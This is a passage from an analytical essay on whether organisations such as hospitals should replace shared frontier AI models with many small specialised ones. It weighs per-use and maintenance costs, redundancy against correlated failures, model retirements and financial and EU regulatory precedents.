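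An outage could have a similar effect. If half the hospitals use one large supplier as their fallback and half use another, an outage at the first may send all its customers to the second on the same day. Having two suppliers protects the hospitals only if each supplier keeps enough spare capacity to serve both groups.

A hospital could instead keep a large open-weight model on its own machine, as Hokkaido University Hospital does. Other hospitals could not then use up the machine's capacity, although one machine might not handle an eightfold rise in demand either. For diagnoses that can wait, the hospital could fall back on its own coders, provided it still employs enough of them and gives them regular practice on difficult cases.

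## What many small models cost to build and maintain

The fifth premise is that organisations can pay for and maintain many small models. Each model has a cost per use and a fixed yearly cost for upkeep. Small models cost much less per use, but ten of them can cost nearly ten times as much to maintain as one. They therefore save money mainly on tasks that an organisation repeats millions of times a year.

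### The cost of each use

In 2025, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and arithmetic to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It did not estimate the saving in dollars. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a machine serving one narrow task is harder to keep busy than one serving everybody, and that cost estimates often leave out set-up and the specialists who maintain the system. They say "the jury is still out" on whether these objections wipe out the saving.

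The gap is even wider at late 2026 prices. According to Willison (2026), a blogger who tracks them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, one-eightieth as much.

Willison warns that prices per token can be misleading because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that a typical task cost from $0.04 to $0.25 with Claude Haiku 5.5, depending on how long the model reasoned. The firm's full set of tests cost $1,336 to run with Qwen3.8 27B and $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of about tenfold, which is at the low end of the 2025 estimate.

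The cheapest rented models pose a problem for the proposal because they come from the same few companies as the frontier models. A hospital can rent one and get most of the saving without becoming any less dependent on those companies.

Running a model on one's own machine is cheap only if the machine is busy. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a cloud machine that rents for $2,241 a month. The machine would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to cost less than a service charging $0.60 per million tokens, and 14.9 billion to cost less than one charging $0.15. They estimate that it can process only 288 million a month, and conclude that token prices alone do not justify the machine.

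That capacity looks far too low. It equals about 110 tokens a second, but in the same tests 200 simultaneous simulated users each received 20 to 27 tokens a second, or more than 4,000 in total. At that rate, a machine that was busy 70% of the time would process about 8 billion tokens a month, enough to undercut the more expensive service but not the cheaper one. However, a hospital that used the machine for a single task would rarely have 200 simultaneous users overnight.

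Other estimates vary just as widely. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a high-end gaming card would take about 24 years to pay for itself at 1 million tokens a day, but about ten months at 30 million. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that a small model on a $2,000 card would pay for itself in 0.4 to 3 months, depending on which commercial service it replaces. Both papers count only hardware and electricity costs.

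A hospital could also pay another company to run an open-weight model. In the experiments for *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), 472 million tokens from Google's Gemma 3 12B cost $30.66, or about 6.5 cents per million. If that company failed, the hospital could have another run the same model.

### What each model needs over its life

Building a small model can cost very little. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports a computing cost of $5 to $15 to fine-tune a model that classifies records of terrorist attacks. The model runs on an ordinary computer and can classify every record in the database in under six minutes. Political scientists who need to classify a database only once don't have to maintain the model afterwards, but a hospital that uses a model every day does.

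Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google observed in 2015 that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. Their paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, is named for the later cost of shortcuts that programmers take to finish sooner. The paper estimated that machine-learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, with most of the rest moving data in and out of the model. A hospital with ten separate models may therefore have ten sets of this surrounding software.

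Sculley and colleagues also warned that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a hospital alters one field in its referral form, a classifier may weigh all the other fields differently after retraining. Improving one model in a voting group can also make the group worse, if that model's remaining errors are more like the other models' errors. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) notes that later studies also found that data and operations cause more work than modelling.

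Over its life, each model needs:

- **Task data.** Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning.
- **Evaluation.** Somebody has to assemble cases with known answers and decide what counts as correct.
- **Monitoring for drift.** Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when a model's inputs, or the world they describe, change.
- **Security updates.** These apply mostly to the software that runs the model.
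- **Retraining.** New diagnosis codes or a new style of letter can make it necessary.
- **Documentation.** It should record the base model, teacher and data, and when to withdraw the model.
- **Staff who understand it.** One person is not enough, because that person may leave.

Renting a model removes only some of this work. The American hospital system UW Health rents software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that staff detected the fall through the hospital's monitoring, then redesigned the template and retrained the people who used it.

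*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) drew on interviews with 21 experts and found no well-resourced plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. One expert recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Many hospitals might have missed the error. If large hospitals struggle to monitor the models they have, a small clinic is unlikely to be able to monitor ten.

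Specialised models need maintenance as much as general ones. *From surveillance to intelligence*, a review of machine learning for tracking drug-resistant infections, cites a laboratory classifier that lost accuracy over 18 months without retraining. According to the review, the larger and more regular costs usually come after a model goes into use.

Nobody has a reliable figure for what many small models cost to build and maintain. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI in health care, of which 57% reported operating costs and 28% reported the cost of introducing the system. They also describe a chatbot that a hospital in Southeast Asia withdrew after 14 months. Departments had to keep its content up to date on top of their usual work, and the hospital paid for licences, hosting and support. Few people used the chatbot, and other systems already did much of the same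 job.

### The break-even volume

The number of uses a year at which a small model pays for itself is

fixed yearly cost / saving per use

Suppose a hospital sends a frontier model requests with 750 tokens of input and 100 of output. At the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, each request costs one cent. If the hospital's own small model can do the job for a tenth of a cent, it saves 0.9 cents per request. With upkeep of $150,000 a year, the hospital breaks even at about 17 million requests a year. Apart from the token prices, these figures are illustrative.

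Seventeen million uses a year is about 46,000 a day. Airbnb's assistant, which handles 80,000 exchanges a day, would exceed that. A hospital that codes 500 diagnoses a day would spend $150,000 and save about $1,600 a year. A simple letter classifier might need only $10,000 of upkeep, but it would still have to sort 1.1 million letters a year to cover that.

The hospital's own model compares much less favourably with a cheap rented model. GPT-6 Luna handles the same request for about a hundredth of a cent, which is less than the hospital's model costs to run. Even if the hospital's model ran for free, the hospital would have to use it 1.2 billion times a year to break even. Owning a small model therefore saves money mainly when it replaces a frontier model on a task that a cheap rented model cannot do well enough.

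Accuracy can matter more than either price. If a clerk earning $30 an hour takes two minutes to correct a wrong code, each error costs $1. A small model that makes one more error per hundred uses than the frontier model costs more than it saves, even before upkeep. If it makes one fewer error per hundred uses, it saves $0.019 per use instead of $0.009 and breaks even at about 8 million uses. A hospital could therefore gain more from the accuracy that fine-tuning adds on narrow tasks than from cheaper computing.

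#### Paying for redundancy

The table shows what happens when the hospital adds protection against failure, assuming each small model costs $150,000 a year plus a tenth of a cent per use.

| Arrangement | Fixed cost a year | Saving per use | Break-even uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | $150,000 | $0.009 | 17 million |
| One small model, with 5% of requests sent to the frontier model | $150,000 | $0.00855 | 18 million |
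| Two independently built models, one on standby | $300,000 | $0.009 | 33 million |
| Two independently built models, both used every time | $300,000 | $0.008 | 38 million |
| Three independently built models that vote | $450,000 | $0.007 | 64 million |

Sending hard cases to a frontier model barely changes the break-even volume, which helps to explain why people favour mixed systems. Adding a second independent model doubles it. If the hospital saves money by using the same base model, training data and maintenance team for both models, it loses much of the protection against correlated failure that the second model was meant to provide.

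Redundancy may still be worth buying as insurance. In the earlier example of ten hospitals and a coding agency, switching from one shared model to ten independent ones cut the number of hospital-months the agency could not cover from 96 to 3.5 per century. If the shared model costs the group $150,000 a year and ten separate models cost $1.5 million a year, the separate models cost an extra $135 million over the century, or about $1.5 million for each uncovered hospital-month they prevent.

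Few hospitals would pay that much to avoid a month of late bills, though they might for a system that patients' lives depend on. If a third of the ten models' failures had a common cause, the hospitals would still spend $135 million and the agency would be as overstretched as before.

### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation produces an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for one task. Many adapters can share one base model, so they are a popular way to reduce computing and maintenance.

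Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices (tables of numbers). A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can change them all. Low-rank adaptation keeps *W* fixed and uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together *A* and *B* hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*, and training changes only those. If the same ratio holds throughout a model with 7 billion parameters, ten fine-tuned copies take up 140 gigabytes, while one base model with ten adapters takes up less than 15.

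The machine can keep the base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. Coding, letter-sorting and dictation notes then share one machine, which is idle less often than each of three separate machines would be. This largely answers the objection about idle hardware.

Adapters also reduce upkeep. Suppose that $100,000 of each model's yearly $150,000 pays for the machine, the base model and the software around it, and $50,000 pays for work on the task itself. Ten adapters on one base model share the $100,000, so together they cost $600,000 a year instead of the $1.5 million that ten separate models would cost.

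Running all ten tasks as adapters on one base model is the cheapest form of specialisation, but it also gives the least protection against correlated failure, because the tasks share that model. If the base model handles a certain kind of wording badly, all ten tasks may suffer, since fine-tuning often leaves such weaknesses in place. If the machine breaks or somebody installs a faulty version of the base model, all ten stop together. A company could cut costs further by running adapters for hundreds of hospitals on one base model, but a fault in that model could then affect them all.

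Adapters also tie the hospital to its base model. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares adapters to a programmer's private changes to someone else's software, which the programmer has to redo when a new version comes out. A hospital that replaces its base model has to retrain and retest all ten adapters.

It could compromise by keeping base models from two families and training a second adapter only for the three tasks it most needs to keep running. On the same assumptions, two base models and thirteen adapters would cost $850,000 a year. The second adapters would protect those tasks from many faults in either base model.

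### When a model gets old

People who rent a model have to replace it when the supplier retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most general models, but on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The Taiwanese hospital that uses GPT-4o to write nursing notes has until 14 January 2027 to switch, if it still gets the model directly from OpenAI.

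Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes model retirements to the "cost and complexity of maintaining public access". If one of the richest AI companies finds it too costly to keep all its old models running, a hospital should not expect to maintain ten small ones cheaply. The comparison is imperfect, because offering a large model to the public takes a lot of scarce computing power, while a small model needs only one modest machine.

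Replacing a rented model well takes work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes how Casey, Roberts and colleagues do it at Verint, which sells more than a dozen products built on language models and has to replace the models about once a year. One product answers 5.3 million questions a month, mainly for call-centre staff. When Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement, the team considered eleven replacements. Three people marked 146 answers by hand to find out how far the team could trust automatic marking, and the team then compared the models' accuracy, style and speed.

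No affordable candidate worked in every region and could also process files, so they chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for files. The new arrangement was cheaper, faster and at least as accurate as the old one. Being forced to replace a model can therefore leave users better off, provided they have the staff to test the options.

Many users don't prepare for a model's retirement. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes that programmers made to public software projects to move them off retired models. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, though only about 40% of these late changes fixed something that had broken. Longer notice seemed to help. When Anthropic gave about two months, 79% to 97% of changes were late, compared with 14% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. In one project, an app for identifying dog breeds began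 to call every dog a golden retriever, a failure that was easy to miss.

A retirement can therefore cause correlated failure, even though the supplier announces it in advance. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, programmers made 25 times as many of these changes as in a typical earlier week. Only 8% of the changes that named a replacement moved to a different company, so retirements do little to spread users among suppliers.

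A rented model is harder to replace once it has been specialised. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model along with the original, and from 6 January 2027 its existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs themselves. In Kim's data, the typical model change added 6 lines of code if the software relied only on written instructions to the model, and 693 if it used a fine-tuned one. The 693 figure comes from only 62 cases, and a smaller hand-checked sample suggests a few hundred lines. AI coding assistants helped with at least 43% of the changes, so this work may be getting cheaper.

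An organisation that owns its model does not face a shutdown date set by a vendor. OpenAI will switch off whisper-1, its rented speech model, on 26 February 2027, but hospitals that have downloaded the open-weight Whisper can keep using it and replace it when they choose, so they do not all have to switch in the same week.

A model becomes less suitable as drug names, diagnosis codes and doctors' habits change. The software that runs it also needs security fixes, and a new version of that software may no longer support the model. The person who trained the model may have left by then.

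A rented model usually stops with an error message on a date the supplier has announced, whereas an owned model can keep producing worse answers for years. Owners can guard against this by setting a date each year when the model must pass the same tests as its possible replacements.

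## Who would diversify, and what policy could do

The sixth premise is that someone has reason to adopt small specialised models. Some organisations clearly do. Lausanne's hospital had to keep patient records in-house, and a company with tens of millions of routine requests a year can save money. But while cost and privacy are reasons to use a small model, they don't give an organisation a reason to choose a different one from everybody else. If hospitals consider nothing else, most will fine-tune whichever cheap base model is best that year, and the sector will end up with many small models that have the same faults.

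### Why the popular model is often the sensible choice

Suppose one of the ten hospitals that share a coding model switches to an independent model, at an extra cost of $135,000 a year. The agency can cover two hospitals at a time. Over a century, the hospital that switches pays an extra $13.5 million and avoids about 9.3 months with neither a model nor the agency's help. The other nine avoid about 2.3 such months in total, because one fewer hospital competes for the agency when the shared model fails.

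Leaving out the agency's fees, the move benefits the ten hospitals as a group if an uncovered month costs more than about $1.2 million. The hospital that moves gains only if the month costs it more than about $1.5 million. Between the two figures, the hospital will stay with the shared model even though the group would be better off if it left.

That gap is fairly small because the hospital keeps 80% of the benefit, but it grows as other hospitals leave the shared model. Once only three hospitals share the model, the next to leave keeps a third of the benefit, and the rest goes to the two that remain, which the agency can now cover fully. A market might therefore diversify somewhat without help and then stop too early.

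The incentive to diversify is even weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. If every hospital miscodes the same type of tumour, the national cancer registry becomes less accurate, but no hospital earns anything by preventing that.

Other pressures push buyers towards the same product. A hospital that chose an unusual model has to justify that choice if the model fails, but if a widely used model fails and every hospital's bills are late, insurers will probably extend the deadline. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to bundling, saying that Microsoft's all-in-one office software helped it promote its Copilot assistant. A more accurate shared algorithm can also be each firm's best choice even when all the firms would do better if none used it, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed for hiring.

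Regulation can also discourage diversification. *Model Monoculture Risk* (2026) argues that banks facing strict rules on credit scoring may buy pre-certified tools from the same few vendors. This would improve the governance of each bank's model but make the models more alike. The argument is plausible, though the paper does not measure how often this happens.

Even a public-spirited buyer lacks the information needed to diversify. As the blogger elmerdata points out in *Algorithmic Monoculture*, no buyer can work out how closely its model's judgement matches the rest of the market's, because that depends on what everyone else bought.

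### The precedent from banking

*Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (Wagner, 2010) and *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examine a similar problem in banking. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over different kinds of loan, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, they are more likely to fail together.

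Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, to farms and to shops. Each year the loss on each kind is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, independently of the other. A bank fails if its average loss is above 90% of the maximum.

| What the banks hold | Each bank fails | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One holds only farm loans, the other only shop loans | 10% of years | 1% of years |
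| Both hold half of each | 2% | 2% |
| One holds two-thirds farm loans, the other two-thirds shop loans | 2.25% | 1.5% |

The even mix is safest for each bank, whatever the other does. But it makes both banks twice as likely to fail together as when they hold separate loans. If farm loans lose the maximum and shop loans lose 82% of it, each mixed bank loses 91% of the maximum and both fail. With separate loans, only the farm bank would fail.

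In the third arrangement, each bank is slightly more likely to fail, but double failures fall by a quarter. Society benefits if two banks failing at once do more damage than three failing at different times. Neither bank would choose this arrangement on its own, so Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways from one another.

The example understates the danger in one respect because it caps the losses. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013) found that diversification becomes harmful when only about 2% of shocks come from a distribution in which extreme losses are unusually common.

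Hospitals could repeat the banks' mistake if they all diversify in the same way. If each of the ten hospitals buys the same three coding models and takes a majority vote, each will be safer than it was with one model, but whenever two of the models agree on a wrong code, all ten will record it. Different sets of three models would protect each hospital about as well and overlap less.

Bank regulators have an advantage here, because banks have to report what they hold. Hospitals do not generally report which base models they use.

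### What financial regulators already require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and, before signing one for an important function, consider whether it would make them too dependent on a supplier that is hard to replace. They must also have a plan for leaving the supplier. European supervisors directly oversee the technology companies they designate as critical, and named the first 19 in November 2025.

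Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that oversight of the four companies' cloud services would begin on 13 July. In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee all nine. They have not yet decided who will pay for this oversight and are consulting until 19 January 2027 (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

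A bank whose supplier is on the British list still has to make its own contingency plans, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes.

Both regimes mainly address the loss of a supplier. They may also reduce faulty updates, since suppliers have to manage changes carefully. But the regimes do little about similar errors in separate models. A bank could satisfy its supervisor by planning to switch from Claude to GPT in an emergency, even though the two models might misjudge the same borrowers.

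Neither regime limits how many banks may use one supplier. Both also focus on companies that supply services, so a hundred banks that had each downloaded the same open-weight model might not show up as a concentration.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that an unknown error in widely used open-source model components could lead many firms to misprice credit. It also warned that trading models could push firms into similar positions, and that an outage at a major AI provider could stop urgent payments. Firms may lack the information or incentives to consider such effects on the whole system. AI companies could one day join the list of critical third parties, but the Bank noted that specialised and niche providers may be hard to identify. Replacing a few large suppliers with hundreds of small ones would make critical providers harder to identify.

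A year later, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was running scenarios and simulations that included herding, in which traders all move the same way (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, made non-binding recommendations in *Progress and peril*. It said that supervisors need a better view of AI use in markets to detect herding and shared exposures caused by models. It also said that rules on cyber resilience should reflect how heavily finance relies on a few technology companies.

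### Whether the EU AI Act favours general models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that lobbying by developers of large models left the EU's AI Act with tighter restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

The EU's AI Act can require more paperwork for a small hiring tool than for a mid-sized general-purpose model, because it imposes detailed duties on AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The developer of a small model that screens job applicants must manage its risks, check its training data, document it and provide for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have fewer duties, which include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Only developers of the most advanced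 general-purpose models must also assess risks, report incidents and take cybersecurity measures.

But the comparison with doctors is misleading, because the Act regulates what a model is used for more than what type of model it is. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants, that tool counts as high-risk too, and the company can take on the developer's duties. Almost no duties apply to a specialised model that sorts invoices. The real advantage for makers of general models is that they can exclude high-risk uses in their terms and leave compliance to customers.

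The timetable also weakens the complaint. Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Under that proposal, developers of general models would have obligations under the Act before makers of specialised hiring tools do.

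A hospital that fine-tunes a base model would rarely count as the developer of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The more serious gap for correlated failure is that the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk can miss small models that many organisations rely on. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar test for AI could count how many organisations depend on a base model, however small.

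### Finding out which models are alike

To apply such a test, a regulator would need to know each model's ancestry. The US House chairs' proposed bill of materials would help, but it is only a recommendation. The EU already requires something close to it for general-purpose models. In the Commission's template for the public summary of training data, developers are to name any general-purpose model they modified and any they used to generate training data. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A hospital's fine-tuned coding model would normally fall outside the rule.

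Disclosure should also cover training data. According to elmerdata, a 2022 study by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models' outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

Regulators could also directly measure how correlated the models' errors are. A health ministry might send every hospital the same anonymised diagnoses to code and compare the mistakes, without needing access to the models or their training data. The ministry would then know which errors to expect at every hospital, even if it didn't know why the models shared them.

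A study of hiring illustrates what such an audit could find. According to elmerdata, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used assessments from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who had applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have brought the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, but applicants actually needed 25 to reach that level.

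Pymetrics supplied hundreds of specialised models, and 42 of them screened applicants for more than one employer. The variety did help, since each of the 939 applicants whom the researchers scored with all 495 applicable models passed at least one. Someone rejected everywhere may therefore have been unlucky in which models screened them.

The study recommends that public agencies monitor monoculture as a separate risk. According to elmerdata, no agency does this yet. New York City already requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits compare how a tool treats different groups and do not measure how many employers use it. Enforcement has also been weak. In a review of 32 companies, state auditors found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

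### Buying and building with public money

A government that pays for all ten hospitals bears the cost of a simultaneous failure, so it has an incentive to diversify that each hospital lacks. It could require that no family of base models supply more than a third of its hospitals, or pay the extra upkeep for hospitals that choose an unusual one. But central buyers usually want one large contract at a discount, and a health service that buys the same coding model for every hospital exposes them all to the same failure.

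Gahntz, a technology policy adviser, recommends in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that governments use public purchasing to support alternative suppliers, and adopt rules that make AI products work together and changing cloud provider cheaper. Gahntz considers these measures worthwhile however the AI market develops. Easier switching would mainly protect customers against losing a supplier, since they could still all switch to the same one.

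Governments can also pay for models of their own. Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe needs the most useful models more than the most powerful. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) opposes tying European industry to American AI companies because Caffarra expects this would deepen its dependence. Caffarra attributes the opposing view to the writer Anton Leicht: Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise but needs American frontier models because it lacks its own.

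A small national model would protect a country if a foreign provider withdrew its service, but it would not prevent shared errors if every hospital adopted it. Funding three modest models from separate teams would reduce shared errors more than funding one excellent model, though each of the three would probably be less accurate.

### Rival remedies for the same risk

Organisations can reduce the risk in other ways, several of them cheaper than building small specialised models.

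| Remedy | Risk addressed | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently built small specialised models | Loss of a supplier and shared errors | Upkeep of every model | Most share base models, teachers or data |
| Contracts with several large providers | Loss of one supplier | Testing every task on each model | Similar errors, and sometimes the same cloud or government |
| An open-weight copy in reserve | Loss of any supplier | A machine and regular tests | No help if nobody notices that the main model is wrong |
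| Staff or ordinary software | Loss of a supplier, and errors that checks can catch | Wages and practice | Too slow for a large backlog |
| Stronger safeguards on the large models | Faults and attacks in a shared model | Falls mostly on the supplier | One missed fault reaches every user |

Few measures work better than a reserve model against failures that everyone can see. Suppose the ten hospitals keep their shared model, which fails in 1% of months, and each also holds a copy of one open-weight model as a reserve. Suppose the reserve fails in 3% of months, at all ten hospitals at once, but independently of the main model. The hospitals would then lose both models about once in 280 years. Over a century, this would leave about 2.9 hospital-months that the agency could not cover, compared with 3.5 for ten independent models.

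It is also much cheaper. The machine costs each hospital $2,241 a month, or about $27,000 a year, excluding the work of testing it, compared with $150,000 for the upkeep of an independent model. The reserve must differ from the main model and run outside its cloud, but the hospitals don't need to differ from one another.

A reserve doesn't help when wrong codes look right, because nobody knows when to switch. Human checks are more useful here. If a hospital codes 500 diagnoses a day, its staff could code 25 of them by hand without seeing the model's answers. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs about $23,000 a year. In a normal month, a model with a 3% error rate would get about 22 of the 750 checked diagnoses wrong. If a bad update doubled the error rate, it would get about 45 wrong, far more than chance would explain.

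The daily sample also keeps a few people in practice for an outage. They could not do all the work, since coding each day's 500 diagnoses by hand takes about 42 hours of labour. The diagnoses that are hard for the models may also be hard for human coders.

Better safeguards on a large model protect all its customers at once. If the supplier cuts the shared model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the hospital-months that the agency cannot cover fall from 96 to 48 a century, without extra work for the hospitals. But to match ten independent models, the shared model would have to fail only once in about 230 years. No supplier can credibly promise that, and safeguards would not have stopped the US government's order in June 2026.

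### Whether the market will stay concentrated

Gahntz sets out four futures for the AI market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one. In the future most favourable to the proposal, "Specialized Frontiers", general models are largely interchangeable, and the best model for a field comes from whoever has private data and close ties to that industry. Companies would specialise because it was profitable. Gahntz thinks this future would suit Europe, with its large industrial base.

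Small specialised models would not end concentration. Gahntz expects that chip makers and owners of computing power would still dominate, as in all four futures, and that concentration might get worse among the companies selling finished products. The best hospital-coding company, for instance, could win every hospital as a customer. The sector would then depend on one small specialised model instead of a large general one, and would still fail all at once if that model failed.

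In "Big AI", each generation of models takes more computing power, private data and money than the last, and only the largest companies can keep up. Investors seem to be preparing for something like this. The BIS reports that the five largest data-centre companies are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, perhaps partly because they expect only a few winners. They could be wrong, and the BIS warns of a bust. Gahntz argues that only "Big AI" would justify the leading laboratories' valuations.

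The main reason to doubt it is that capable models are getting cheaper to copy and run. The Bank of England listed the cost of advanced models as a force for concentration and the wide availability of open-source models as a force against it. The Brussels think tank CFG imagined a future in which a shortage of data slows progress and small local models spread. Progress had not stalled by late 2026, so if small models do spread, they will have to do so while the most advanced models keep improving.

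*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by Vance-Law and Bligen at the Decentralization Research Center, draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They conclude that only chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. Working alternatives exist everywhere else, they argue, and do not have to match the frontier. Policy recommendations are due in 2027.

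The interviews and case studies show that people can build alternatives, but not whether many organisations will choose them. The interviewees build or study such systems, and builders wrote the three case studies. Frontier-scale training is also a large exception, because many small models learn from the large ones it produces.
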